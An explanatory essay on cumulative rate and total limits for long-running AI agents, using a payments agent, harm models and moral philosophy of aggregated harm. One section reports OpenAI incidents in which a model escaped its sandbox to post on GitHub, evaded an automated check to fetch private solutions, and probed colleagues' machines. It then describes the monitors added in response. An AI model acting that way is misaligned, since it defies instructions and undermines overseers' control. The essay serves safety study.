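# Safe limits on repeated action by long-running AI agents

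## What it means to limit an agent over a long run

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions with tools, without a person approving each one. It usually consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is software that turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it builds its test agents this way.

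An action is one step that affects something outside the model, such as making a payment, sending a message or restarting a server. Drafting an email is therefore not an action. A run is everything one agent does from when it receives a task until it finishes or someone stops it, and can include one action or many thousands.

Whether an agent has behaved well can depend on the horizon, which is the length of time or number of actions over which one judges its behaviour. The horizon can differ from the length of a run. For example, if a firm starts a new agent on its invoices every morning, each run lasts a few hours, but the firm's accountants care about the results over the whole month.

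Many controls on agents are per-action rules, which allow or forbid an action without regard to earlier actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the common design, in which the system blocks an action that the rules disallow and asks the user before a sensitive one. A cumulative limit allows or forbids the next action based on what the agent has already done. If *a*ₙ is the agent's *n*th action, a per-action rule is a function *f*(*a*ₙ), while a cumulative limit is a function *g*(*a*ₙ; *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁). An action that passes a per-action rule once will therefore pass it every time. A human approver who looks at each request with no record of the earlier ones is also applying a per-action rule.

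### A payments agent with a $200 rule

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers and lets it send at most $200 per transfer. The rule stops a misplaced decimal point from turning a $150 invoice into a $15,000 payment, but it doesn't limit the total. At one transfer every ten seconds, the agent could send $100,000 in about 83 minutes through 500 transfers of $200, and a reviewer who checked any one of them might find nothing to object to.

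A setting like this is called low-stakes because no small number of decisions can do much damage. The name is misleading for the five hundred transfers, which can do much damage together.

The company could add two kinds of cumulative limit. A rate limit caps the number of actions in any period of a stated length, say 10 transfers in any 24 hours. The agent can then send at most $2,000 a day, so sending the same $100,000 would take about 50 days. This gives the company time to notice a problem. A bookkeeper who checks the account every Friday will see a strange pattern after at most $14,000 has gone. If nobody checks, the rate limit only spreads the loss over about seven weeks.

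A total limit caps the number of actions, or their total cost or risk, over the whole run. With a cap of 25 transfers, the company cannot lose more than $5,000 through this agent, whether or not anyone is watching. But a total limit does not control pace, so all 25 transfers could go out in the first five minutes, before anyone had a chance to look at the first. Unlike the rate limit, it also prevents the agent from paying a 26th invoice until someone steps in, even if the invoice is genuine.

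The most that the agent could send under each combination of rules is simple to work out:

| Rules in force | In 1 day | In 7 days | In 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per transfer only | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| plus 10 transfers a day | $2,000 | $14,000 | $100,000 |
| plus 25 transfers in all | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| plus both | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

"No bound" here means that the rule sets no bound; an empty account would still stop the agent. With both limits in place, an agent that sends as much as it can uses up its 25 transfers on the third day.

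A limit's budget is the amount it allows, and its ledger is the record of how much of that amount the agent has used. A cumulative limit needs a ledger, unlike a per-action rule, and most of the practical problems with cumulative limits come from keeping one. Limits also differ in how they handle an action that would exceed the budget, such as transfer 26. A hard limit stops the transfer, while a soft limit triggers a warning, a pause or a request to reconsider, and the payment may still go through.

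### Three controls that a cumulative limit can be mistaken for

Companies already restrict the agents they run, and some of these restrictions look enough like cumulative limits that an operator might think the problem is solved.

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take. The payments agent may read invoices and call the bank's payment interface, but it may not change a supplier's account details. These limits are useful, but permission to make a payment usually allows any number of payments. Withdrawing that permission would prevent the $100,000 loss, but it would also stop the agent from paying anyone.

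Caps on computing are easier to confuse with cumulative limits, because they do keep a running total. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents in one set of METR tests could each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. Operators have good reason to want such a cap. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its researchers' median daily spending on coding agents reached $2,400 in October 2026, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. But the cap limits the operator's bill, which has little to do with the harm an agent causes. If each $200 transfer costs the company one cent of computing, a $10,000 cap would allow a million transfers, or $200 million. An agent that spent the whole night reasoning about one awkward invoice might hit the same cap after sending $200.

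Limits on the length of a run stop an agent after a certain time or amount of work. METR gives its test agents a limit on time and another on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such a limit restricts the number of actions only indirectly, because that number also depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that makes a $200 transfer every ten seconds can make 360 transfers in an hour, for a total of $72,000. When the hour is up, somebody can start another run with a new time limit.

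Some runs may soon have no planned end. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a "persistent mode" for Codex, its coding agent, according to a Wired report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). The agent would keep working until someone put it to sleep, and would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. "Twenty-five transfers per run" is a poor specification for such an agent because it could mean 25 this week or 25 ever, depending on when someone ends the run. Whoever writes the limit has to state separately the time period it covers.

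### How long agents now work

None of this mattered much while agents gave up or finished within a few minutes. Evidence about how difficult a task agents can complete and evidence about how long they actually run both help show how far that has changed, but people often confuse the two.

The best-known measure of difficulty is METR's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran each agent about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In that study, OpenAI's o3 model reached about 110 minutes, and the figure for the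 best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Time horizons have grown quickly since then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces METR's estimates from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs hard tasks that a model fails to estimate the upper limit of its ability, and Lee explains that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

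METR has since extended the measurement in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles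 about every 3.6 months. Those two figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand.

Despite its name, the time horizon does not measure how long an agent works. METR is explicit about this: the figure expresses the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A 16-hour time horizon therefore does not translate into 16 hours of unattended running, still less into a number of payments or messages. (It is also a different thing from the horizon of a limit, which the operator chooses.)

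There is less evidence on how long agents actually run, but it points the same way. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that long-running models may act autonomously over "hours, days, or even weeks". Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that some agents at Monks, S4 Capital's marketing business, run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and that sizable projects take several days. The source is a company executive, who also claims that the coding agents made no mistakes over those runs, and no outside check supports his account. Most of the work so far is code for the agency's own software, but Monks is now adapting the same setup to social media, where agents would answer series of comments. Each reply would be public under a client's name as soon as the agent posted it, so it matters whether the agent posts five or five thousand.

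Sceptics argue that the headline figures overstate what agents can do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software tasks. METR's own data support his point about reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI released about their internal work to show that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools. On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents finished an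 estimated 35% without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

These are good reasons to doubt that agents can replace researchers, but repeated actions remain a concern because an agent that fails at its task has still done whatever it did along the way. For example, payments it sent to suppliers are not reversed when the run fails. Agents can also fail by repeating themselves. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 to the agent repeating actions that had already failed. This fault was much rarer in o1, a later model, accounting for 2 of 32 failed runs. Cumulative limits are needed when an agent can keep going for days but is far from reliable, and on present evidence that describes the agents now in use.

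The company with the payments agent, and anyone in its position, still has two questions to answer. The first is how actions that a sensible reviewer would accept one at a time can do serious harm together, whether through error, accumulated risk or the agent working towards something that nobody would have approved. The second is how to specify limits on the frequency and number of actions. This includes deciding what a limit of 10 a day or 25 in all guarantees, what the ledger has to record, and how to choose the numbers.

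## How acceptable actions add up to harm

Actions that a reviewer would accept one at a time can do serious harm together in at least six ways. Each way has a different harm function, which gives the total harm *H* from the actions an agent has taken so far. Sometimes *H* depends only on the number of actions, *n*. Other times it depends on how close together the actions come, or on what they produce in combination. An operator who knows the harm function can usually tell whether a rate limit, a total limit or neither would help.

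### Addition

In the simplest case, each action does the same small amount of harm, *c*, so *n* actions do a total harm of *H*(*n*) = *cn*. Suppose the payments agent misreads a discount and overpays every invoice by $4. A reviewer who noticed one such error might not bother to reverse it. After 500 transfers the company has lost $2,000, and after 50,000 it has lost $200,000. Average losses from rare errors grow in the same way. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times.

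A total limit of *N* actions works well here because it caps the loss at *cN*, or $100 for 25 transfers. A rate limit of 10 transfers a day would let the company lose $40 a day until somebody noticed the error. If the harm varies from one action to the next, the ledger should record the summed cost instead of the number of actions, since 25 errors of $4 and 25 errors of $40 give the same count.

### Thresholds

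Some harms appear only after a capacity runs out. If the capacity allows *K* actions and exceeding it causes damage *D*, then *H*(*n*) is zero up to *K* and *D* afterwards. Suppose the company's account holds $60,000, of which it needs $40,000 for wages on Friday. The agent can send 100 transfers of $200 without affecting the wages. Transfer 101 leaves too little to pay them, although it looks exactly like the previous 100.

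Thresholds also make trials misleading. A company that tested the agent on 50 invoices would measure no harm, and might then predict no harm from 500.

A total limit below *K* prevents the damage if the capacity does not refill. If it does refill, as when a mail server accepts 100 messages an hour, a rate limit below that level fits better. In both cases the operator must know what else uses the same capacity. If a colleague has already spent $10,000 from the account, the agent's safe number of transfers falls from 100 to 50.

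Crossing a threshold can also mean gaining an ability. Großmann describes a hypothetical hacking group that can break into familiar systems but would give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the architecture to the group, interprets logs and adapts some existing code. Each piece of help is permissible by itself, but together they make the break-in feasible. Limits are hard to set in such cases because nobody knows in advance how much help will be enough.

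### Harm that heals

Other harms fade if the agent leaves enough time between actions. Let *S* be a stock of harm that gains *x* in every period and loses a share *d* of whatever is there:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*S*ₜ + *x*

The stock settles at *x*/*d*, where the loss *dS* equals the gain *x*. Suppose the payments agent emails suppliers with queries about their invoices, and a clerk closes a tenth of the open queries each day. At 2 emails a day, the number of open queries rises to about 13 after ten days and settles at 20. At 20 emails a day, it settles at 200.

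The total number of emails matters much less. Two a day come to 730 in a year, but the clerk never has more than 20 open queries. If the agent sent all 730 on one day, the clerk would have 730 open at once. The formula also gives the rate limit. A clerk who can cope with 50 open queries can take 0.1 × 50 = 5 new ones a day.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what agents may access, describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a log that an agent reads. The instruction leads the agent to restart a computer service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to make each restart, but together the restarts can keep the service unavailable. This can also happen without an attacker, because agents sometimes repeat an action that has already failed.

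The paper gives no figures for this case, but suppose each restart takes the service offline for 2 minutes. With one restart a day, the service is offline 0.14% of the time. This rises to 3.3% with one restart an hour and 20% with one every ten minutes. With a restart every 2 minutes, the service is always offline.

At 2 minutes each, 720 restarts cause 24 hours of downtime whether the agent spreads them over two years or makes them back to back. Someone who cared only about total downtime would therefore treat restarts as a case of addition and want a total limit. But most users would hardly notice 2 minutes a night, whereas losing the service for a whole day could do them serious harm. For these users, the harm depends on the share of recent time that the service was down, which falls once the restarts stop.

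A rate limit of three restarts in any 24 hours keeps downtime to 6 minutes a day, or 0.42%. A total limit of 25 restarts would permit 50 minutes of downtime in one day, and months later it could block a restart that the service needs.

### Feedback

With feedback, each action makes the next one more damaging. Suppose the payments agent compares each invoice with the last one it paid to the same supplier, and accepts any increase of up to 10%. The fair price is $50 a month, but the supplier adds 10% every time. The first overpayment is $5, but each payment becomes the baseline for the next, so the overpayment on invoice *k* is 50(1.1ᵏ − 1) dollars. By the twelfth invoice it has reached $107, and the company has lost $576 in all, compared with $60 if each overpayment had stayed at $5.

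All twelve invoices pass both the $200 rule and the 10% check. The check compares each invoice only with the most recent payment, which the agent's earlier mistakes have already inflated.

A rate limit would not have helped, because the invoices arrived only once a month. A limit on total payments is more useful, especially a low one, because most of the loss comes from later payments. If the agent could pay each supplier only six times before somebody compared the price with the contract, the company would lose $124 by then.

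Feedback can also occur through the data a system learns from. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues of predictive policing software, which uses crime reports to decide where to send police. Officers observe more crime in the areas they patrol, and their reports lead the software to send still more officers there. The researchers showed that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even if the officers' observations accurately reflect the crime rate wherever they go. The city's total number of patrols need not rise, so a cap on that total would not prevent the problem. An operator would have to count patrols by area or limit how much one week's reports can change the next week's assignments.

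### Combination

The harm functions so far depend on the number, size or timing of actions. In a combination, the harm depends on which actions occur together, even though each is harmless alone. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine, and the harm *H* stays at zero through the first two, but after the third anyone with the link can read a confidential document.

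Großmann cites Glukhov and colleagues (2025), who showed that individually safe answers from a model can be combined to reveal harmful information.

Counting the steps cannot prevent this. An agent could find an internal file, move it into a workspace folder and create a public link either to that file or to a brochure the company already publishes. The two runs would contain the same number of actions of each kind, so a limit based on those numbers must allow both or stop both. A cap of 25 actions would let the agent expose eight files, while a cap of two would prevent it from doing much of its job.

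A count can work if it tracks a specific kind of outcome. Here the company could count internal files that become public and set the limit at zero. The ledger would then have to record where each file came from and keep that record when the agent moves or renames the file, which is much more work than counting actions.

The payments agent is an easier case. It can pay a $1,000 invoice in five transfers of $200. Each transfer satisfies the per-transfer rule, and five transfers are well within a cap of 25. If the company wants a person to approve any invoice above $200, it should add up the transfers for each invoice. The second transfer would then bring the total to $400, which exceeds the limit.

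### What OpenAI saw in a long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of an internal model whose actions together became a problem. The company had designed this general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. About two months before publishing the account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It then allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

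In one evaluation, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions call for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

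In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automated check blocked the first attempt, and the model got round the check through steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was taking these steps to avoid the check.

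OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. Its explanation was that monitoring individual actions no longer sufficed to track what the whole sequence was working towards. Before restoring access, the company made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, so that the tests would better resemble long runs in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models were worse at this during long runs.
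- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one miss, the model started a second coding session with a permissive setting it did not need. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command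 timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

This is useful evidence that the problem occurs in real work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has solved it. The account doesn't include a catch rate or the number of replays. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not attempt the same misaligned action again, so some of the improvement could be chance. It's debatable whether the third miss was minor, because only a timeout prevented the damage.

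None of the four changes limits the number of actions, understandably, since a single post caused the harm in the GitHub incident. An operator could, however, count attempts to get past a restriction and pause the run after the third. That might have interrupted the hour-long search for a weakness in the sandbox, if the sandbox recorded the failed attempts. It would probably not have stopped the model from retrieving private solutions, since OpenAI mentions only one blocked attempt before the workaround.

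Lin and colleagues tested a system that monitors a whole sequence of actions. It keeps a compact summary of the run so far and updates it with each proposed action. It then estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up, and allows, holds or blocks the action. In tests on recorded runs, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe long runs. When it guarded agents as they worked, its safety rate was 72.92%, and it preserved 90.38% of task utility. The second test is closer to how a company would use such a system, and its safety rate leaves considerable risk for other controls to address.

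### Loss of friction

Many rules work partly because the actions they permit take people time and effort. Suppose a clerk used to pay the company's suppliers by hand and could make 30 transfers a day. In practice, the $200 rule then limited payments to $6,000 a day. Under the same rule, an agent that sends a transfer every ten seconds can make 8,640 a day, worth up to about $1.7 million. Du and colleagues make a similar point about access controls in general, which rest on the assumption that people act at a limited rate.

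Großmann extends the argument to public institutions. Anyone could always submit hundreds of comments or applications, but the time and money involved kept most people from doing it. For this he cites a position paper, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the effort of writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting records keeps the number of submissions within what staff can read. AI removes much of that effort, while agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. The submissions can cause trouble even if they are not false or abusive.

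Suppose an agency's staff can read 200 comments a day and normally receive 150. If one person's agent files 5,000 in an afternoon, the staff can read only 50 of the extra comments a day, so the backlog takes 100 working days to clear. Everyone else's comments wait in the same queue. According to the paper, each participant can still gain visibility by submitting more, even though this slows the channel for all of them.

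The paper's main real case is from the United States, where coordinated activists sent local election offices large numbers of public-records requests after the 2020 election. Places such as Maricopa County had to move substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. The paper also cites research finding that AI-written arguments were comparable to human ones, and sometimes preferred, and that AI-text detectors did worse after the text was paraphrased or lightly edited.

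The Maricopa case is good evidence that a flood of requests can overwhelm an office, but the activists did this without advanced tools. The claim that AI agents will cause more such floods is inferred from falling costs. The inference seems reasonable, but the paper does not document any agency that agents have already overwhelmed.

One objection is that institutions will adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI is advancing so fast that institutions will have years to adjust instead of decades. They don't estimate how fast agencies can change, so their reply is hard to assess. They also point out that the obvious adaptations have drawbacks. An agency could use AI to sort submissions, but sorting errors would affect who gets a hearing. It could require more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, but both favour people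 with more resources.

In a longer draft of the argument, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) suggest changing the channel itself. For example, participants could vote on short statements instead of submitting free text, or an agency could consult randomly selected panels of citizens. Both methods require a way to verify that each participant is a real person.

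The same requirement applies to rate limits, which the researchers also recommend. A limit on each agent does little if 100 people each have an agent that files 50 comments, because the agency still receives 5,000. The agency therefore has to keep the ledger itself and count submissions by person. Even then, it would accept 50 comments from each of 100 real people unless the limit per person were much lower than 50.

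### Matching the limit to the route

A single series of actions can follow several of these routes at once. For instance, the effect of queries to suppliers fades as the clerk closes them, but past a certain number the clerk may also start missing payment deadlines. The operator should then work out a limit for each route and apply the strictest.

| Route | What the harm depends on | Limit that helps | What does not work |
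|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of actions, or their summed cost | Total limit | A rate limit alone, if nobody checks |
| Threshold | Whether use exceeds capacity | Total limit below the capacity, or a rate limit if it refills | Extrapolating from a small trial |
| Harm that heals | Frequency of actions | Rate limit | A total limit, which allows a burst and later blocks needed actions |
| Feedback | How far earlier actions have raised the damage from the next | Low total limit that resets only after a review | A rate limit alone, which only delays the growth |
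| Combination | Which actions occur together | Limit on the harmful outcome, often zero, or review of the whole sequence | Any limit on the number of steps |
| Loss of friction | Submissions from all senders, compared with what staff can handle | Rate limit per person, kept by the institution | Separate limits on each agent |

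## Whether every act can be acceptable when the total is not

Someone could defend the reviewer who approved all 500 of the payments agent's transfers. If each transfer really was acceptable, the defence goes, then so were all 500 together. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for about fifty years, mostly using cases about pollution, voting and torture. It is easier to assess as a list of premises:

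- P1: Each act, taken alone, makes no difference that matters.
- P2: Whether an act is acceptable does not depend on the other acts.
- P3: If every act in a series is acceptable, so is the series.
- Conclusion: The harmful series is acceptable.

The argument also assumes that an act is acceptable if it makes no difference that matters. The conclusion then follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises or this assumption. If only P1 is false, a reviewer could solve the problem by judging each act more accurately, but if P2 or P3 is false, even a reviewer who judges every act correctly will allow some harmful series.

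### Harms too small to notice

A harm can be real even if nobody notices it. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each eats one villager's plateful. A week later they return with moral qualms. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but no bandit has done any of them a harm they could detect.

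Glover argues that a fraction of a harm should count as a fraction instead of as zero, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains. One bean is a hundredth of a lunch, and each bandit takes a hundred beans, so each has taken the equivalent of one lunch, as in the first raid. Each of the payments agent's $4 overpayments is likewise a small but real loss.

McMahan (2021) restates two versions of Derek Parfit's torturers case, a harder form of the same problem. In the first, each of a thousand torturers gives a single victim many electric shocks, imperceptible one by one, that together cause great suffering. In the second, each torturer presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of a thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Most people think both groups act wrongly. The first group is easier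 to condemn, because each torturer's own acts add up to great suffering for one person.

Parfit gave two explanations of what the second group does wrong. One rejects P1 because it treats imperceptible harms as real harms. The other rejects P2 because it holds that an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own contribution seems negligible (Parfit 1984, *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*). He later withdrew the second explanation, writing in a rough draft that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together (Parfit 1988, *What We Together Do*).

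### The chance of triggering the harm

It is hard to believe that a pain can get worse without feeling worse. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, agrees, but he still thinks P1 is false. He imagines one victim attached to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing when no switches are on and is in tremendous pain when all of them are. Supposedly, the victim can never tell whether one more switch is on.

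Kagan argues that this case is impossible. Suppose we ask the victim at every stage whether he is in pain, and at the start he answers no. If every stage felt the same as the one before, he would still have to answer no after the last switch, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be slight and easy to miss. For example, he might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

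If some act must make a difference but nobody knows which, the sensible measure of each act is its expected effect, which is the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability. Kagan's example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore adds, on average, 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to the order.

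The same calculation works at any scale. Suppose an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a loss of 1,000 units. Its expected cost is

(1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1 unit.

If the act brings a benefit of 0.4 units, it does more harm than good on average, even though it will probably do no harm. A thousand such acts would bring 400 units of benefit and an expected loss of 1,000. If each act brought 3 units instead, both the single act and the series would be worthwhile. Counting the expected loss from each act therefore gives the same verdict on a single act as on the series.

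Dividing the total harm equally among the acts would give the same answer here, but Kagan rejects that method. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Under equal division, each person gets credit for five lives. The fifth person could then claim to be right to join this rescue instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die, even though joining made no difference.

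Julia Nefsky doubts that expected effects solve the problem. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes the problem as arising whenever enough people could prevent or reduce a serious harm by making some choice, but one person's choice on any given occasion does not seem to make a difference. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a critic's account of her earlier survey of the debate, reports her objection that a person in such a case has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one. The chance in a particular case may also be below the average. Supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock, and someone who knows about them may be confident that sales are far from the point where orders would change.

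If a buffer cuts the chance in the example above from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls from 1 unit to 0.1, and an act that brings 0.4 units of benefit now seems acceptable. Kagan accepts that special knowledge can change whether an act is acceptable. A customer who knows that exactly 66 other chickens will sell today can buy the 67th without doing any harm, because the butcher will order two crates either way.

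*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) gives another reply to Nefsky, arguing that these cases always involve either many small differences or a few large ones, and that both have about the same expected value. This seems right as a claim about averages, because if some acts are further than average from the trigger, others must be closer. But it doesn't help with a person who has good evidence that their own act is far from the trigger.

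Nefsky's objection has less force when one agent performs the whole series. A customer who is far from the trigger can buy one chicken and stop, but an agent that keeps acting will reach the trigger by itself. If the payments agent draws on an account that also has to cover wages, a reviewer must know how many transfers came before to tell which one leaves too little for wages. P2 is therefore false here, and a more accurate estimate of a typical transfer's expected cost would not change that.

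Nefsky questions the assumption that links P1 to the rest of the argument, rejecting the step from "it won't make a difference" to "there is no reason to do it". By the same reasoning, someone could have a reason to avoid an act that would be harmless by itself.

### One person and a thousand steps

In most of these cases, many people act once each. Quinn introduced a case in which one person makes all the choices and suffers all the effects in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), and Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it in detail in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The self-torturer wears a device that delivers a constant electric current. It is off at setting 0, and the pain is unbearable at the highest setting, say 1,000. She gets $100,000 each time she moves up one setting, but she can never go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her.

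Moving up looks rational at every step, because the next setting feels no worse and pays $100,000 more, and money and pain are all she cares about. But if she keeps going to setting 1,000, she will have $100 million and be in such agony that she would gladly return all the money to get back to setting 0. She prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought most of us resemble the self-torturer. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he points out that one more bite of food gives us pleasure without making us look fatter, but very many bites do make us look fatter. He suggests that smoking and idleness may work similarly.

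One response is again to reject P1. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the self-torturer first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. This difference is evidence that the next setting is slightly more painful, and she should weigh the extra pain against the extra money. At some point, the money will no longer be worth the pain.

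Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this does not work for every case with the same structure. Suppose each cigarette gives a pleasure worth *b* and carries an independent chance *p* of causing a cancer that would cost *L*. The expected value of one more cigarette is

*b* − *pL*.

This formula doesn't depend on how many cigarettes the person has already smoked. So, according to the orthodox theory of rational choice, someone whose preferences stay the same should either always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then stop.

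A defender of the orthodox theory could accept this result and say that anyone who rejects the lifetime risk should refuse the first cigarette too. This is reasonable when costs simply add up, as with $4 overpayments. It is less convincing when someone will accept only a limited amount of harm in exchange for a benefit. The self-torturer will trade mild pain for money, but no amount of money would make up for lasting agony. Similarly, a company might tolerate small payment errors but refuse to risk missing its payroll.

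Tenenbaum and Raffman also give two examples that count against P2. In one, researchers offer Barry, who has chronic back pain, $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Because he faces only one choice, not a series like the self-torturer, he can reasonably accept even if his pain is already at a level where she ought to have stopped.

In the second example, a self-torturer with amnesia forgets each step as soon as he has taken it and does not expect another. He seems rational at every step, even though he ends up in agony. A person who remembered the earlier steps and still took every one would seem irrational. A human approver with no record of earlier requests is like the man with amnesia, and may approve a disastrous total without making a mistake on any single request.

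### Fixing a stopping point

Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If she decides on setting 25, she should stop there, even though 26 will look better at that point.

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar answer. He argues that if she dropped her plan at 25, her reason for taking one more step would apply just as well at 26 and 27, so she could expect to continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it. This expectation gives her a reason to keep to the plan.

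Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she has no reason to expect this if she is rational. She knows the last setting is unacceptable, so she could go on to 26 and stop there. She would then have another $100,000 and feel no worse than at 25, and it would be odd to call her irrational for it.

Their alternative starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book, which have no exact point at which they succeed or fail. The author could skip any one hour of work and still finish the book, but will never finish if they skip them all. The project therefore requires enough hours of work overall and permits the author to work at any particular hour, even if reading the newspaper would be more pleasant.

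In the same way, a life relatively free of pain requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere acceptable and permits her to refuse the money at a particular step. If she goes too far, her series of choices is irrational, even though no single choice in it may be. This directly contradicts P3. It also means there may be a range of acceptable stopping points with no best one.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's account fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects. He thinks their case for revising the theory of rational choice fails if these projects are only instances of the sorites, the ancient paradox about how many grains make a heap. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete.

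Someone setting a limit can leave much of this debate unsettled, because both sides agree that the self-torturer must stop before the end. They disagree about whether she has to stop exactly where she planned, and the answer depends on how far she can trust her later choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that she is rational and fully controls where she stops. They grant that if her only options were to keep to the plan or continue to the end, she should keep to the plan.

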